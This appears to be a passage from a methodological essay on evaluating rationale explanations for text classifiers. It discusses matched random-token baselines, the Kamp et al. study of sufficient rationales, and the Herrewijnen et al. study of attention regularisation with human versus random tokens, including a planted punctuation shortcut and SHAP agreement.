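Random tokens are a weak baseline because many of them are function words. A method that always picked adjectives would outperform them on most film reviews, regardless of which adjectives the classifier used. Zhao and Aletras found in examples that attribution methods tended to select adjectives for film reviews, but proper nouns and prepositions for a biomedical task. Part of a method's advantage over random tokens may therefore come from choosing a suitable word class.

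A stricter baseline would replace each selected token with a random token of the same word class and similar frequency from the same text. For the rationale "superb, never, acting", it could replace "superb" with "thin" and "acting" with "plot". Suppose that, over many reviews, a method has an average comprehensiveness of 0.52, compared with 0.05 for ordinary random tokens and 0.30 for matched ones. The method's lead falls from 0.47 to 0.22 with the stricter baseline, so more than half of it came from the types of words the method selected.

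This would also help with lexical bias. If a method selected full stops, the baseline would replace them with other common punctuation marks, so the method would gain from favouring punctuation only if it chose the marks that influenced the classifier.

A brief search found no study of text classifiers that uses a baseline matched on word class and frequency. The comparisons described here match only the number of tokens. Matching word class and frequency would require a part-of-speech tagger, a word-frequency table and many more classifier runs. With 100 matched selections for each of 1,000 reviews, testing a single rationale length would take 100,000 runs, but no retraining.

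Matching words would be difficult in short texts. The invented review contains no other adverb to replace "never", so researchers would have to skip that word or accept a poor match. A faithful method could also fail this test if the classifier gives similar weight to all adjectives, because no adjective would then be a better choice than the others. Beating the matched baseline would show that a method distinguishes between words of the same kind, which users need when they ask why "superb" mattered and "thin" did not.

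### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

If a rationale contains the information that decides a label, it should also be useful for training. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this with human rationales from six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and e-SNLI. They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters, three times per task.

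They compared ERASER's sufficiency, where lower is better, with two other results. One was how well a model could learn to identify the tokens in the rationale. The other was how much the rationales improved classification through attention regularisation, which trains a classifier to pay attention to the marked words. Its training loss has two parts:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

Here y and ŷ are the true and predicted labels, a has ones for rationale tokens and zeros for all others, and â contains the classifier's attention weights. The second term is larger when the classifier puts more attention on words outside the rationale. At test time, the classifier receives the text without any marks.

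Across the six datasets, sufficiency did not correlate with how well models identified the tokens. For BERT, better sufficiency was associated with larger gains in classification, but the correlation of −0.49 was not significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent. Training with rationales had mixed effects, improving BERT's average results on only 6 of 14 task versions. The largest benefit highlighted was in argument detection, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14% on new topics but by only 1% on familiar ones.

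When individual texts were compared, the classifiers surprisingly tended to be right more often on those whose rationales had poor sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words, and they rename it "contextual impact".

Part of this pattern may come from the formula. Their example uses the probability of the true label, not the predicted one. If they did so throughout, sufficiency could reach 0.92 for a text whose true label gets a probability of 0.92, but only 0.20 for a misclassified text whose true label gets 0.20. Most of the texts with the highest sufficiency would then be ones the classifier got right, whatever their rationales contained.

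The study still gives good reason not to treat a sufficiency score as a measure of how informative a rationale is. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a rationale can show exactly what a classifier used without helping to train a better one. This test also takes more work than the random baselines, because it requires repeated training and human rationales for the training data.

### Human rationales against random tokens

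An improvement after attention regularisation doesn't prove that the marked words were informative either. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the previous study lacked. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to attend either to human rationales or to an equal number of random tokens, taken from outside the rationales where possible. The tasks were classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and identifying which side of an issue a text takes.

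Random tokens often improved the results about as much as human rationales did. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra training goal acts as noise and prevents overfitting. To check this, they trained the models on shuffled labels, which a model can only memorise. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without regularisation, but not when regularised with either human rationales or random tokens, and the loss curves for the two were similar.

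Human rationales had a clearer advantage when the researchers planted a shortcut in punctuation. In some of 500 film reviews, they changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks if the review was positive, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation pattern reversed. The table shows BERT's F1 scores for one version of the attention loss, with 25%, 50% and 75% of the training reviews modified.

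| Trained to pay attention to | Unmodified reviews | Reversed punctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No particular words | 0.89 / 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Random tokens | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.09 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Human rationales | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.27 / 0.07 / 0.01 |

With 75% of the reviews modified, human rationales raised the score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random tokens hardly helped. BERT had therefore learned more from the reviewers' words. But it scored only 0.01 when the punctuation was reversed, so it still followed the punctuation whenever the shortcut was present. The advantage of human rationales also depended on the loss. With another version of the loss, and the shortcut in half the training reviews, random tokens did better than human rationales on unmodified reviews (0.85 against 0.75).

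SHAP explanations did not reflect these changes. The researchers measured agreement between SHAP scores and human rationales as the chance that a token marked in the rationale scored higher than an unmarked one. They acknowledge that regularisation may have changed the models' decisions only slightly, or that SHAP may have missed the change.

The measure is also not very sensitive to punctuation. Suppose a review has 100 unmarked tokens, ten of them question marks. If SHAP moved all ten from above every marked word to below every marked word, agreement would rise by only 0.10. Checking directly whether SHAP ranked the question marks at the top would be more informative. The researchers had already planted a generic token and confirmed that the models followed it, so this check would have been close to the test of lexical bias that Bastings and colleagues' nonsense words can't provide.
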